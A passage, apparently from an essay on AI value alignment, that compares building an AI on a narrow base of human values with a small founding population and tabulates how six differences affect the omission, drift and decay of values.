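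With a base of only 20 random people, the result depends on who is picked. There is an 82% chance that none of them wants such a hell. But if one does, that person has a 5% chance of becoming dictator, which lowers the average value to about −4. The note treats this problem as a decisive reason not to start from a random dictator, and a better bargaining rule would protect both a wide base and a narrow one.

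### The differences and the three claims

The table shows how the six differences bear on the claims that a small base omits values at the start, that its values drift afterwards, and that demanding content decays. "Safer" and "more dangerous" describe a narrow base for an AI relative to a small founding population.

| Difference | Omission | Wandering | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software allows exact copies | More dangerous, because chance variation no longer fills gaps | Safer, unless developers retrain the AI | Safer, unless developers retrain the AI |
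| Extrapolation reasons from a starting point | Safer if reflection converges, more dangerous if it diverges | Safer if reflection converges, more dangerous if it diverges | Little direct effect |
| Designers can learn about values they lack | Safer if they respect wishes they don't share | Little direct effect | Safer, because the AI can study the written record |
| Values have no agreed ranking | More dangerous, because nobody can prove what is missing | More dangerous, because results don't correct errors | Safer, because Henrich's mechanism applies mainly to skills |
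| A dominant AI may have no rivals or migrants | More dangerous, because outsiders may be unable to add values | Safer from competitive pressure, but with less outside correction | More dangerous, because nobody may be able to reteach what is lost |
| The AI acts everywhere at once | More dangerous, because no separate society keeps the missing value | More dangerous, because any change affects everyone | More dangerous, because any loss affects everyone |
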